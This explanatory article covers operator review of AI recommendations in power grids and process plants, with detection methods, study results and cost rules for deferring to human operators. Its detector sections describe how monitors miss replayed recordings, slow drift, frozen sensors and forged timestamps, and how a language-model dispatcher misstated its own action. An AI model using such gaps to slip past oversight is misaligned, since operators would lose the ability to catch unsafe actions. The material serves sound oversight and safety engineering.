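# Operator review of AI recommendations outside normal operating limits

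## What is operator review, and when is an AI recommendation out of range?

Operator review is a safeguard for AI systems that help run machinery, networks or business processes. The AI recommends an action, a rule classifies it as routine or unusual, and an operator decides on the unusual ones before they are carried out. The operator is the person on duty who is responsible for the running system and can accept, change or reject the AI's recommendation. Power grids, process plants and companies that use AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) all use some form of operator review.

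An AI tool in a grid control room might recommend switching, which opens or closes circuit breakers to redirect power, or load shedding, which cuts off some customers to protect the rest. On most days, the tool recommends one or two switching actions and the operator agrees. But suppose several power stations are down for maintenance, a storm has damaged a major line, and the tool recommends cutting off 500 megawatts of demand in one city. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, gives nearly this case as one that a utility could flag for review, since a sudden recommendation to shed a large load may point to a faulty model or to tampering.

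An out-of-range recommendation may also be correct, so an operator cannot dismiss it just because it is strange. For example, on 25 May 2025 MISO, which coordinates the grid across a large part of the central United States, ordered the utility Entergy to shed 500 megawatts of load in and around New Orleans. No AI was involved. According to Entergy's *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025), the causes included generators out of service and a 500-kilovolt line that severe weather had damaged in March.

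### Advisory systems, closed-loop systems and the operating envelope

The tool in the example is an advisory system: it proposes actions but cannot carry them out without a person. A closed-loop system carries out its own decisions, usually within set limits. One product can be both, adjusting voltages by itself but needing approval before it sheds load. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in six other countries, makes a similar distinction between passive and active AI. It advises caution with active systems, because a problem can grow before the operators know of it.

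Both systems have several kinds of limit. A setpoint is the target value at which a controller holds a quantity, such as the voltage at a substation. An alarm limit is the value at which the control system alerts the operator, and engineers usually set it short of the point of damage so the operator has time to respond. For a transmission grid, *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) lists three operating constraints: thermal limits (how much power a line can carry before it overheats), voltage limits, and N-1 security, the rule that the grid must survive the loss of any single component. Engineers often express the thermal limit as a loading ratio, ρ, which is the flow on a line divided by the most it can carry. A value near one means the line is close to its limit, and a lasting overload may disconnect it.

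The operating envelope is wider than any of these. It is the whole range of conditions and actions that engineers designed and approved the system for. It can include how many lines may be out at once, how much load the tool may recommend shedding, and which data feeds must be working.

### Three meanings of "out of range"

People use "out of range" for three situations: the plant is in an abnormal state, the inputs lie outside the range of the AI's training data, or the recommended action breaks a limit. Any one of these can occur without the other two.

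The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) defines five legal states for a transmission system: normal, alert, emergency, blackout and restoration. A system can be outside the normal state even when every voltage and power flow is within its limits. For example, it is in the alert state if the loss of one more listed component would break a limit even after corrective action. It enters the emergency state when a limit is broken, or when certain tools and facilities have been out of action for more than 30 minutes.

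A plant can be in an abnormal state that the AI was trained to handle. During extreme fire weather, US utilities switch off lines that might start a wildfire, and the rest of the network has to carry the power. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (Chehade and Zhu, 2026) describes a language model trained to recommend which further lines to open so that the utility sheds less load. All 200 scenarios in the study, on a simulated network of 186 lines, represented such shutoffs, so missing lines are the usual case for that model. If it recommends opening two more lines when the rules allow three, and the resulting flows stay within limits, then only the plant is out of range.

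The training range is the range of conditions represented in the AI's training data. Suppose a large data centre opens in the city. As Stewart and colleagues point out, the demand of such a site follows its computing work, not the weather or the time of day, which grid forecasts have traditionally relied on. The grid is healthy, no limit is near, and the tool recommends a modest switch that breaks no rule. But the tool based this recommendation on a pattern of demand that was not in its training data, so its past record is weak evidence that the switch is a good one. CISA and its partners describe the gradual form of this problem as model drift, a loss of accuracy as new data departs from the training data.

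The tool can recommend an action that would breach a limit even when the grid is in its normal state and every input is familiar. For example, it might recommend opening a line, which would shift that line's power to a parallel line and raise the parallel line's loading ratio from 0.8 to 1.1. A simple rule-based check can catch this mistake.

Some limits apply to the action itself. Chehade and Zhu's software flags any plan that opens a line already out of service or opens more than the three lines allowed. Other limits apply to the action's result and take a calculation to check. The standard AC power-flow calculation works out voltages and flows across the network. The language model's plans failed it in half of the scenarios before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning cut that to below 10%.

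Such a calculation is only as reliable as the grid model it uses. Three days before the New Orleans load shed, Entergy and MISO agreed to relieve the expected congestion by rerouting power, and earlier on the day of the load shed MISO confirmed that the plan would work. MISO's real-time models then showed that voltage problems would prevent the plan from working, while Entergy's models, which were narrower in scope, still showed that it would work. Two competent control rooms, each using its own checker, would have reached opposite conclusions about the same recommendation.

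The three conditions tend to occur together. Abnormal states are rare, so training data usually contains few of them, and an AI working from unfamiliar inputs is more likely to recommend something that breaks a limit. The 500-megawatt recommendation might be out of range in all three senses. Recording which ones apply is still useful because the operator has to do something different in each case. If the recommendation breaks a limit, the operator needs to check the limit and whether anything justifies crossing it. If the inputs are unfamiliar, the operator has to find evidence that does not come from the AI.

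### Low confidence and high consequence

Low confidence, meaning the AI's own estimate that it may be wrong, is a separate ground for review that is easy to confuse with being out of range. On a familiar day, the tool may give low confidence scores to two switching plans of almost equal merit, although everything is in range. It is more dangerous when a model gives a high confidence score on inputs unlike anything in its training data. Because this can happen, a confidence score cannot replace a test of whether the inputs are within the training range.

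A recommendation is high-consequence if an error in it could have serious effects. A utility may want a person to approve a planned switch that leaves a hospital on a single supply line for an hour, even if the switch is routine, correct and within every limit. Stewart and colleagues also match the level of human oversight to consequence. They would let an AI write outage messages to customers unattended, but they think one that controls a transmission breaker should work under human supervision. They add that control should return to the operator or to a conservative rule-based backup when the AI's output is beyond expected bounds or its confidence is low.

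### The protocol in outline

Whatever the reason for review, the protocol has the same seven steps: detect, hold, route, review, decide, log and fall back. In the control room, software compares each recommendation with the operating limits, the training range and a review threshold, which is the level of risk, distance or confidence at which a person must review the recommendation. The load-shedding recommendation crosses the threshold, so the software holds it before any breaker opens and routes it to someone with the authority and knowledge to judge it. Holding and routing together are called escalation.

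The operator then reviews the evidence and accepts, rejects or changes the recommendation. A change might be to shed 200 megawatts and reroute the rest. The system logs the inputs, the recommendation, the decision and the reason for it, so the utility can later count false flags, which are escalated recommendations that turned out to be sound.

The fallback is the action or control method that applies when the operator sets the AI aside or nobody answers in time. In Chehade and Zhu's design, if none of the candidate plans passes the checks, the software defaults to a safe option such as doing nothing. Doing nothing is sensible when the plans were optional improvements to a stable grid, but it could be the worst choice when a line is overloaded, because the overload continues. For the most serious limits, whose violation could lead to cascading outages, US grid rules usually give the operator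 at most 30 minutes to bring the system back within the limit. Any time a recommendation spends waiting for review counts toward those 30 minutes.

Operator review can fail through automation bias or rubber-stamping even when every step of the protocol is completed. Automation bias is the tendency to act on an automated suggestion despite available contrary evidence (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the automation did not flag it (an error of omission). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both from settings such as aviation. Rubber-stamping is approving recommendations without examining them, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) links it to the number of cases a reviewer must handle. Even an operator who has little trust in the AI can rubber-stamp its recommendations. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) treats automation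 bias as a behaviour of individuals and rubber-stamping as a pattern in institutions.

### Why the hardest cases reach the operator

Escalation sends people the cases in which the AI is least reliable. These are often also the cases they have the least time and practice to handle, which is the central difficulty of operator review.

The general argument is much older than today's AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered process plants and aircraft in which automatic control handled normal running and a person was expected to take over when something went wrong. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can, leaving operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have provided little support for them.

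Bainbridge then looked at what an operator needs in order to take over. Control skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months watching an automated process may handle it like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people recall best what they use often. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing right now. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator called in by an alarm has no time to do that, so a quick decision rests on minimal information. The alarm also comes when something is going wrong with the process, and the operator then needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload.

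Operator review handles monitoring better than the arrangements Bainbridge criticised in her paper. Even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, so she concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring. Escalation is such an alarm, but it leaves open her next question of who notices when the alarm fails. If the software wrongly passes an out-of-range recommendation as routine, that recommendation never enters the review queue.

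A company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than people do, then asks a person to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. On this view, the operator can at most judge at a general level whether a decision is acceptable. If the details must be checked too, the computer has to decide by methods and at a pace that people can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. This seems about right for the load-shedding case. An operator can't redo the tool's optimisation in their head but can find out whether the overload is real and whether anyone has tried rerouting.

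*Ironies of Automation* illustrates its argument with examples but does not report how often operators fail. It also assumes computers that follow specified rules. A system that has learned from data adds a further problem, because nobody has specified what it should do outside its training range.

The New Orleans load shed gives some idea of the time and practice that operators may have, although it didn't involve AI. MISO gave the order by telephone at 4:20 p.m. Five minutes later, Entergy's operators called back to ask about the rerouting plan and learned that it would not work. They began cutting off customers at 4:33, found by 4:39 that their usual procedure had shed only 75 megawatts, and switched to opening breakers on the transmission system. Since joining MISO, Entergy had carried out one earlier load shed of this type, in April 2014, although a winter storm had forced a wider one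 of a different type in 2021.

Bainbridge observed that frequent alarms at least give operators plenty of experience in thinking about the process. The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because operators rarely have to intervene.

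## How does a system detect that a recommendation is out of range?

A detector turns a recommendation, or the readings behind it, into a number and compares that number with a cutoff. The simplest detectors compare one reading with a fixed limit. More complex ones use several readings together, the AI's stated confidence, or the current case's rank among past cases. A stricter cutoff catches more errors but raises more false alarms. A false alarm that triggers escalation is called a false flag.

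### Fixed limits and rate-of-change limits

A fixed limit sets a minimum or maximum for one quantity. For example, the software might flag any recommendation to shed more than 100 megawatts. A rate-of-change limit restricts how much a value may change in a given time. If the tool recommends shedding 20 megawatts at noon and 90 megawatts five minutes later, both values are within the fixed limit, but the 70-megawatt increase would exceed a rate-of-change limit of 30 megawatts per five minutes.

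Process plants use the same checks on outside software that sends values to the control system. Recommendation NE 194 from NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries, specifies configurable limits on each value, its gradient (rate of change) and its freeze time (how long it may stay exactly the same).

Limit checks are easy to run and explain, but they pass anything that stays inside the limits. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested a plain limit alarm on recorded data from a working sodium test loop, after adding artificial disturbances that imitated cyberattacks. The alarm produced no false positives, but across eight kinds of disturbance it flagged a median of only 11% of disturbed readings at the highest of four severity levels, and a median of zero at the other three.

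### Testing the action against physical constraints

A rule-based checker tests the recommended action itself. *RestoreBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that try to repair failed power-flow calculations, includes a checker that needs no simulation. It rejects an action if the device does not exist or is out of service, or if the change would exceed the device's bounds or do nothing. It also rejects an action it has blocked before if the grid is in the same state as when it last did so. Finally, it rejects a request to raise the voltage at a generator that has already reached its upper limit for reactive power, the part of the power flow that supports voltage.

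A simulation can then test the action's consequences. The controller in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) runs each candidate action through an AC power-flow calculation, using forecasts of load and renewable output. The run ends early if the calculation has no solution or if generators cannot change their output fast enough. The simulation leaves out random equipment failures, so an action that passes may still leave the grid unable to withstand such a failure.

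Bahi and Masrur (2026), in *GridAnchor*, show why such checks are useful. They simulated a rural network run by three AI models: a forecaster of load and renewable output, an estimator of voltages, and a dispatcher. The dispatcher was a small language model that set battery power and cut back renewable generation. The researchers then corrupted some of the messages. In the worst case, a unit or scale error in the dispatcher's message pushed the voltage to 6.7% above nominal, against a limit of 5%, even though every measurement was correct and none of the models reported an error. With the researchers' verification software, which compares each message with measurements and a simplified grid model, the voltage at the same step stayed within the limit.

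A simulation can also start from wrong inputs. One of the other detectors in the study ran a full power-flow calculation but used the forecaster's figures without checking them, so it could not flag a bad forecast.

### Control charts

Statistical process control, which Walter Shewhart developed in the 1920s, derives limits from the process's history. On a three-sigma chart, engineers calculate the mean and standard deviation of a quantity during stable operation and draw limits three standard deviations above and below the mean. If the data follow a normal distribution, 99.73% of ordinary points fall within the limits, so about one ordinary point in 370 causes a false alarm.

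Engineers can chart the AI's output as well as the plant's readings. CISA and its partners give the example of using a control chart to pick out unusual predictions from an AI that predicts equipment downtime. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (Burger, 2025) points out that industrial data are often skewed or have several peaks, which causes the standard control limits to raise too many false alarms or miss real shifts. Recommended load shedding would be a poor quantity to chart because nearly every value is zero. The error in the tool's load forecast would probably suit the method better.

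A three-sigma chart of individual readings is slow to detect a small but lasting change. If the mean shifts by 1.5 standard deviations, each new reading has only about a 7% chance of crossing the limit, so the alarm takes 15 readings on average. A moving-average chart plots the average of, say, the last nine readings. If the readings are independent, this average has a third of the standard deviation of a single reading, so its three-sigma limits lie one original standard deviation from the mean. The same shift will typically cross them after six or seven readings. Many plants would want both charts, because a single reading four standard deviations too high triggers an alarm on the first chart but moves the nine-reading average by only 0.44 standard deviations, which is too little to trigger one on the second.

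### Multivariate distance

Two readings can each be ordinary while their combination is very unusual. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a set of readings lies from the average of past data, taking account of how the readings usually vary together:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current readings, μ is the list of their means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and how strongly each pair moves together. For two readings expressed as z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their means, with correlation r, the formula becomes:

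d² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose that temperature and load have a correlation of 0.9 because people use more air conditioning on hot days. Today the temperature is 1.5 standard deviations high and the load is 1.5 standard deviations low. Each reading is well within its own three-sigma limit, but the squared Mahalanobis distance is (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25)/0.19 = 45. If past data follow a joint normal distribution, 95% of ordinary cases have a squared distance below 5.99, so today is far outside the usual pattern. If the load had also been 1.5 standard deviations high, the middle term would have been negative and the squared distance only 2.4.

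A 95% cutoff flags one ordinary case in 20. The utility could raise the cutoff to 13.8, which flags one in 1,000, and today's case would still exceed it easily.

The operator cannot tell from the distance what is wrong. The load meter may have failed, or a large factory may have shut down. Burger makes the same criticism of Hotelling's T² chart, the standard control chart based on this distance, because one number does not identify the variable responsible.

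*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that a detector trained on data from one operating mode of a chemical plant may not work in another. Training it on data from both modes doesn't necessarily help, because the mean then falls between them and a state that belongs to neither can appear normal.

A distance check compares only current inputs with past inputs, so it also misses changes in the effect of an action. Suppose engineers rewire a substation so that opening a certain line now sends its power down a different route. Temperature and load look the same as last month, so the distance is small. But the tool learned the effect of that switch on the old network, and its recommendation may now overload a line. To catch this error, the utility needs a power-flow check with an up-to-date grid model, or a record of how the tool's recent predictions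 turned out.

### Confidence and calibration

Many AI models attach a probability to each output. A model is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the switching plans given 90% confidence are sound. Engineers check this by grouping past recommendations by confidence and counting the sound ones in each group. If only 70% of the plans in the 90% group were sound, the engineers can adjust the scores. A calibrated score is good at identifying borderline recommendations among familiar cases.

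A model's confidence score can be badly wrong outside its training range. Suppose a simple model uses network load to estimate the chance that a switching action is safe. Its training data cover loads from 60% to 90% of peak, and in those data switching is safer when load is lower. The model gives even odds at 80% load, and the logarithm of the odds rises by one for every five points that load falls. At 65% load its confidence is 95%, which may be about right. On an unusually quiet holiday, load drops to 40%, and the same formula gives 99.97%. However, lightly loaded lines can push voltage too high. The training data contained no examples of this, and the confidence rose only because the formula continued the trend from higher loads.

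A neural network can extrapolate in the same way. *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model* (2026) similarly warns that models that predict whether a grid would stay stable after a failure may be inaccurate for failures that were not on the expected list. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) moved a river-temperature model to ten new sites, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. A confidence rule escalated only 8% to 36% of days, while a Mahalanobis check flagged every day.

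### Disagreement among several models

Another approach is to train several models on the same task and flag cases where their answers differ. Training makes the models agree on familiar cases, but nothing makes them agree on unfamiliar ones, so their answers often diverge there. The spread of their answers therefore gives a warning that a single model's confidence does not.

Models trained on the same data can also make the same mistakes. Bahi and Masrur used five forecasters as one of their detectors. These were excellent at detecting figures that the researchers had corrupted, since five fresh forecasts rarely match a corrupted one. But they flagged only 19% of the load-forecast errors that the original forecaster made on its own, because they had learned from the same data and tended to repeat its errors. Bahi and Masrur's own verifier did only a little better, at 27%, because an error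 in the forecast for one location is almost undetectable in measurements taken at the same time.

Disagreement between models is stronger evidence of a problem when the models use different data or methods. For example, before the New Orleans load shed, an automatic comparison of MISO's and Entergy's results could have alerted both control rooms that the rerouting plan was in doubt.

### Conformal prediction

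Conformal prediction sets a cutoff without assuming that the data follow a normal distribution. Engineers collect cases from normal operation that they did not use to train the model, called the calibration set. They give each case a score for how unusual it is, such as its Mahalanobis distance, and score each new case in the same way. With n calibration cases, the new case has this p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

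If four of 999 calibration cases score at least as high as the new case, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Software with a false-alarm limit of 1% would flag the case because 0.005 is below 0.01.

An ordinary case has at most a 1% chance of being flagged at this setting, because a new case that is no different in kind from the other 999 is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, and only the ten highest ranks trigger an alarm. The number of calibration cases limits how strict the setting can be. Matching the 0.27% false-alarm rate of a three-sigma chart requires at least 370 cases.

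The guarantee covers only false alarms, not how many errors the detector catches. A detector that used random numbers as scores would also meet it, but would catch only about 1% of errors.

The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the cases, including the new one, would not change their joint probability. Grid data often violate this because demand changes with the seasons and grows over the years. A calibration set from April may make most August afternoons look unusual.

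Bahi and Masrur tested the guarantee in their simulation. At time steps with no corrupted message, settings of 1%, 5% and 10% produced false-alarm rates of 1.17%, 5.07% and 9.96%. At the 5% setting, the rate rose to 16.7% for correct figures that shared a time step with a corrupted one. The models pass figures to one another and physics links the quantities, so one wrong figure makes the correct ones look wrong. The operator would therefore get more false alarms during an incident.

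False-alarm rates also depended on which cases the researchers pooled. With one calibration set for all six types of figure, the overall rate was exactly 5%, but the rates for individual types ranged from 0.6% to 26%. Using a separate calibration set for each type narrowed the range to between 4.8% and 7.7%. A utility that checks only the overall rate could miss a high false-alarm rate for one type.

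To handle data that change over time, *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) gives calibration cases different weights. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites a proof that the ordinary method still works for many non-exchangeable processes, though with a weaker guarantee.

A conformal martingale instead tests whether the whole stream of data has changed. It accumulates evidence against exchangeability as cases arrive. According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), an alarm set at an evidence level of 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely on a monitored stream. A utility could use such an alarm to learn that its calibration set is out of date, but finding a replacement may be hard. In *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), which studied models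 that keep adapting while in use, reweighting the calibration set for shifted inputs did not stop the alarms.

### Sensor faults and slow drift

Any detector that relies on sensor readings can fail when a sensor does. Blakely compared 11 detectors on several sensor faults. Each detector's score was the chance that it ranked a disturbed reading above a normal one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

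One detector looked for sudden changes between consecutive readings. When Blakely shifted a sensor on the sodium loop by a constant amount, the detector scored 0.500, no better than guessing, because the differences between readings stayed the same. It did even worse, at about 0.44, when he froze sensors at an abnormal value, because a frozen sensor is steadier than a healthy one. Hotelling's T² scored 0.99 on the frozen sensors because it compares levels instead of changes. A freeze-time limit like the one in NE 194 would be a much simpler way to catch a frozen value.

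Replayed data are much harder to detect because a recording of normal operation has normal levels and normal correlations. When Blakely replaced live readings with a recording of earlier normal ones, even the best detector of each type caught essentially none of the replays at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Bahi and Masrur's verifier also did badly at detecting old messages that were consistent with one another, but their five forecasters, which used current data, detected them well. A timestamp check can catch old data that arrive by accident, although an attacker might forge the timestamps.

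Slow drift passes rate-of-change limits because each reading is close to the last. A moving-average chart with a fixed baseline should catch it eventually, but if engineers keep updating the baseline from recent data, the drift becomes part of the baseline. In Bahi and Masrur's study, leaving examples of drift out of the verifier's training cut its detection score for drift from 0.90 to 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even with the examples, the score ranged from 0.12 to 0.90 across training runs.

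An independent measurement helps with all of these faults. CISA and its partners advise training staff to check AI output against readings from other sensors, such as separate temperature or voltage sensors. A long run of alarms with no faulty sensor may mean that the plant has changed. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) treats such alarms as a sign that the model may no longer fit its environment.

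### Detection rates on grid and plant data

A detection rate means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions, notes that a detector in service runs at a single cutoff, so performance averaged over all possible cutoffs can be misleading.

The table gives Bahi and Masrur's results for seven detectors. The middle column is the share of corrupted messages that each detector caught when 1% of sound messages caused a false alarm. The last column is the share of voltages, across all locations and time steps, that were outside the limits in a separate 16-day simulation. In that simulation, software automatically corrected whatever the detector flagged.

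| Detector | Corrupted messages caught | Voltages outside limits |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | 0.0700% |
| Fixed and rate-of-change rules | 72% | 0.0022% |
| Chi-square test on grid measurements | 58% | 0.0002% |
| Isolation forest (isolates unusual points) | 49% | 0.0054% |
| Autoencoder (learns to reconstruct normal data) | 77% | 0.0119% |
| Disagreement among five models | 68% | 0.0009% |
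| Power-flow simulation | 56% | 0.0002% |
| GridAnchor | 81% | 0.0000% |

The autoencoder caught the second-largest share of corrupted messages but left the most voltages outside the limits. The power-flow simulation caught far fewer messages but prevented almost all the violations, because most unsafe actions began with the dispatcher, whose actions the simulation tests directly. Only 3 of the 257 errors that the researchers injected into the forecaster and the estimator led to an unsafe action. A check on the action therefore seems more useful for operator review than its overall detection rate would indicate. Sixteen days were too few to establish that GridAnchor prevents more violations than the other detectors. A version of the disagreement check that ignored errors too small to matter caught 86% of corrupted messages, more than GridAnchor did.

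These results come from a simulated grid, and Blakely's comparison suggests that detection is harder in real plants. He tested the same 11 detectors on the sodium loop and on a simulated chemical plant, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On the simulator, the best of the classical detectors, which include Hotelling's T², caught essentially every disturbed reading for six of the seven disturbances. On the real loop it did so for seven of nine, but its detection of an artificial oscillation in flow fell from 100% to 6%. The neural networks' performance declined much more than the classical detectors'. They caught at least 90% of readings for two disturbances on the simulator, but never more than 12% on the real loop.

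One plant was real and the other simulated, but they also ran different processes, so the comparison cannot show how much of the drop was due to simulation. The sodium loop was in a steady state for nearly all of the record. Blakely expects neural networks to do better in plants that often start up, shut down or change mode, but he could not test this with his data. A grid in a storm is more like those plants, so the classical methods may not keep their lead in the cases that most need review.

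### Language-model systems

A written prompt has no mean or standard deviation, but software can convert it into a list of numbers and measure its distance from past prompts. This method can flag a harmless request because its wording is unusual, or miss a wrong figure in a familiar one. Most checks on language models therefore examine the output rather than the input.

The utility can require each recommendation in a fixed format that states the device, the action, the amount and the expected result. Software rejects anything it cannot read, then applies the same limits, rules and power-flow calculation as for any other tool. It can also compare the model's predicted result with its own calculation. This comparison was useful in Bahi and Masrur's study, where a language-model dispatcher produced a faulty message in 0.38% of time steps without any deliberate corruption. Usually the message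 gave the wrong total for the power that the dispatcher's own action would curtail. The verifier flagged all 18 of these misstatements.

Repeated sampling can be used instead of comparing several models. The software asks one model the same question several times, with some randomness in the answers, and flags the case if the answers differ in substance. This can expose a guess but not a bad input. If the forecast in the prompt is wrong, the model may give the same bad recommendation every time. Repeated sampling distinguished the dispatcher's sound messages from faulty ones slightly less well than simple plausibility rules did, and much less well than the physics-based verifier.

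That dispatcher had under a million parameters and a very narrow task, and the researchers caution that a large language model may fail differently. CISA and its partners say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial control. In RestoreBench, the rule checker is a tool that the AI agent can call or skip. A utility that uses a language model as an advisory system would need to run the checker on every recommendation, outside the model's control.

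## At what level of risk should a recommendation go to an operator?

The right review threshold depends on how likely an error is and how serious it would be. A 5% chance of error is tolerable if the worst outcome is a generator running unnecessarily, but far too high if it is a blackout. Review also takes the operator's time, and the operator may get the case wrong. A utility can account for all this by escalating a recommendation when the expected loss from letting it through is greater than the expected loss from reviewing it.

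### The cost rule

Suppose the grid tool checks whether a line will overload in the next hour. The software starts a reserve generator if the result is "danger" and changes nothing if it is "safe". We count a review as 1 unit of loss, a needless start as 3 and a missed overload as 100. Yu and colleagues chose these values for illustration in their river-temperature study.

The two expected costs are:

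Letting it through = r × (cost of that error)

Reviewing it = (cost of review) + (1 − a) × [p × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)]

Here r is the probability that the AI's answer is wrong, p is the probability of a real danger, and a is reviewer accuracy, the share of escalated cases that the reviewer decides correctly. The last part of the second line is the expected cost of reviewer error. An error causes a miss when there is a danger and a false alarm when there is none.

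If the reviewer is perfect, the threshold is the cost of a review divided by the cost of the error. A "safe" answer should go to the operator when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1/100, or 1%. For a "danger" answer, the threshold is 1/3, or 33%.

Now suppose the reviewer is right 95% of the time. For a "safe" answer, r equals p, so review is worthwhile when 100p exceeds 1 + 0.05 × [100p + 3(1 − p)], which happens when p is above about 1.2%. If the reviewer is right 80% of the time, the threshold rises to about 2.0%.

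The "danger" threshold changes far more, to 76% with the 95% accurate reviewer. Most "danger" answers are correct, and wrongly cancelling one causes a miss that costs 100, while cancelling a false alarm saves only 3. If the tool answers "danger" only when danger is more likely than not, its chance of error is always below 50%, so none of these answers should go to this reviewer. Even the most doubtful one is worth reviewing only if the reviewer is right more than 99% of the time.

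The utility can also have the software start the generator automatically in unreviewed cases where that is cheaper than doing nothing. At these costs, it is cheaper whenever the probability of danger exceeds 2.9%. A 95% accurate reviewer is then worth using only when the probability of danger is between 1.2% and 24%. With an 80% accurate reviewer, the range shrinks to between 2% and 6%, and below about 67% accuracy, no case is worth reviewing.

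### Why one confidence cutoff is wrong

Many systems escalate every answer below a single confidence level. If the utility sets that level at 99% to suit "safe" answers, a "danger" answer with a 10% chance of error goes to a review that costs 1, although the expected loss without review is only 0.3. If it sets the level at 67% to suit "danger" answers, a "safe" answer with a 30% chance of error goes unreviewed, with an expected loss of 30.

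The harm from an error also varies between recommendations of the same kind. An error in shedding 500 megawatts does more harm than an error in shedding 5, so the larger recommendation needs a lower threshold for operator review.

Poor probability estimates are another reason to use several thresholds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the estimated probabilities are wrong, a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer.

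### From Chow's reject option to learning to defer

The rule began with machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading smudged or badly printed characters as a problem of minimising expected cost. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for rejecting a character, that is, declining to classify it, and relates the error rate to the rejection rate.

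*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If an error carries a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of c, the machine should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c. When c is 0.2, the threshold is 80%, so the machine answers whether the probability is 88% or 96%. Engineers calibrating a grid tool should therefore concentrate on probabilities near the threshold.

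Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to rejecting a case and does not account for what happens next. In a control room, someone must then decide the rejected case and may decide it badly. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, test whether a human or a machine should detect failures by using the miss and false-alarm rates of both, the associated losses, and the prior probability of a failure. Separate rates are more realistic than a single accuracy figure because a cautious operator may rarely miss a danger but often raise a false alarm.

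Machine-learning researchers have studied the same problem under the name "learning to defer", in which a model learns when to pass a case to a particular decision-maker. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proves that the older reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case. The paper gives the example of a model that is poor at detecting an unpigmented form of melanoma. If the doctor is even worse at detecting this form, the model should decide those cases itself, despite its uncertainty.

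Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when all errors are equally harmful and review imposes no burden, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. If review does impose a burden, the AI's chance of error must be higher to justify deferring. For example, if any error is 100 times as bad as the burden of one review and the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, review is worthwhile only when the AI's chance of error exceeds 6%. They also argue for training the model and the deferral rule together, so that the model can concentrate on cases where the expert is weak.

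All these rules need a figure for reviewer accuracy, and that figure can depend on which cases the rule sends. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images each. People who received mostly one type of galaxy were less accurate on that type than people who received a balanced mix. The researchers tentatively suggest that participants expected a more even mix and doubted their own correct answers. They also cite studies of airport screening and mammography in which people missed more targets when targets were rare. A 1% threshold produces this kind of queue, because nearly every "safe" answer the operator reviews is correct. A utility that measures reviewer accuracy on a balanced test may therefore get a figure that does not apply in the control room.

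### The cost rule on the Columbia River

Yu and colleagues applied the rule to a model that uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River at The Dalles is above 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. They tested it on 1,208 days in the migration seasons from 2015 onwards, and the model was right on 92.7% of them. The table assumes the reviewer is always right. The first cost is calculated from the savings the study reports.

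| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Model acts alone | 0% | 2.63 |
| Model acts alone, with a cutoff that allows for the cost of misses | 0% | 0.596 |
| Simple confidence rule (Chow's) | 31% | 0.416 |
| Richer risk model | 44% | 0.567 |
| Review every day | 100% | 1.000 |

The richer risk model combined six groups of signals, including confidence, disagreement among models and distance from the training data. It ranked days by their chance of error slightly better than confidence alone, scoring 0.889 against 0.869 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But it cost more, mostly because it sent more days to review. Applying a 1% threshold required identifying very small risks, and the model was trained on only 1,195 past days, with errors on about 100 of them.

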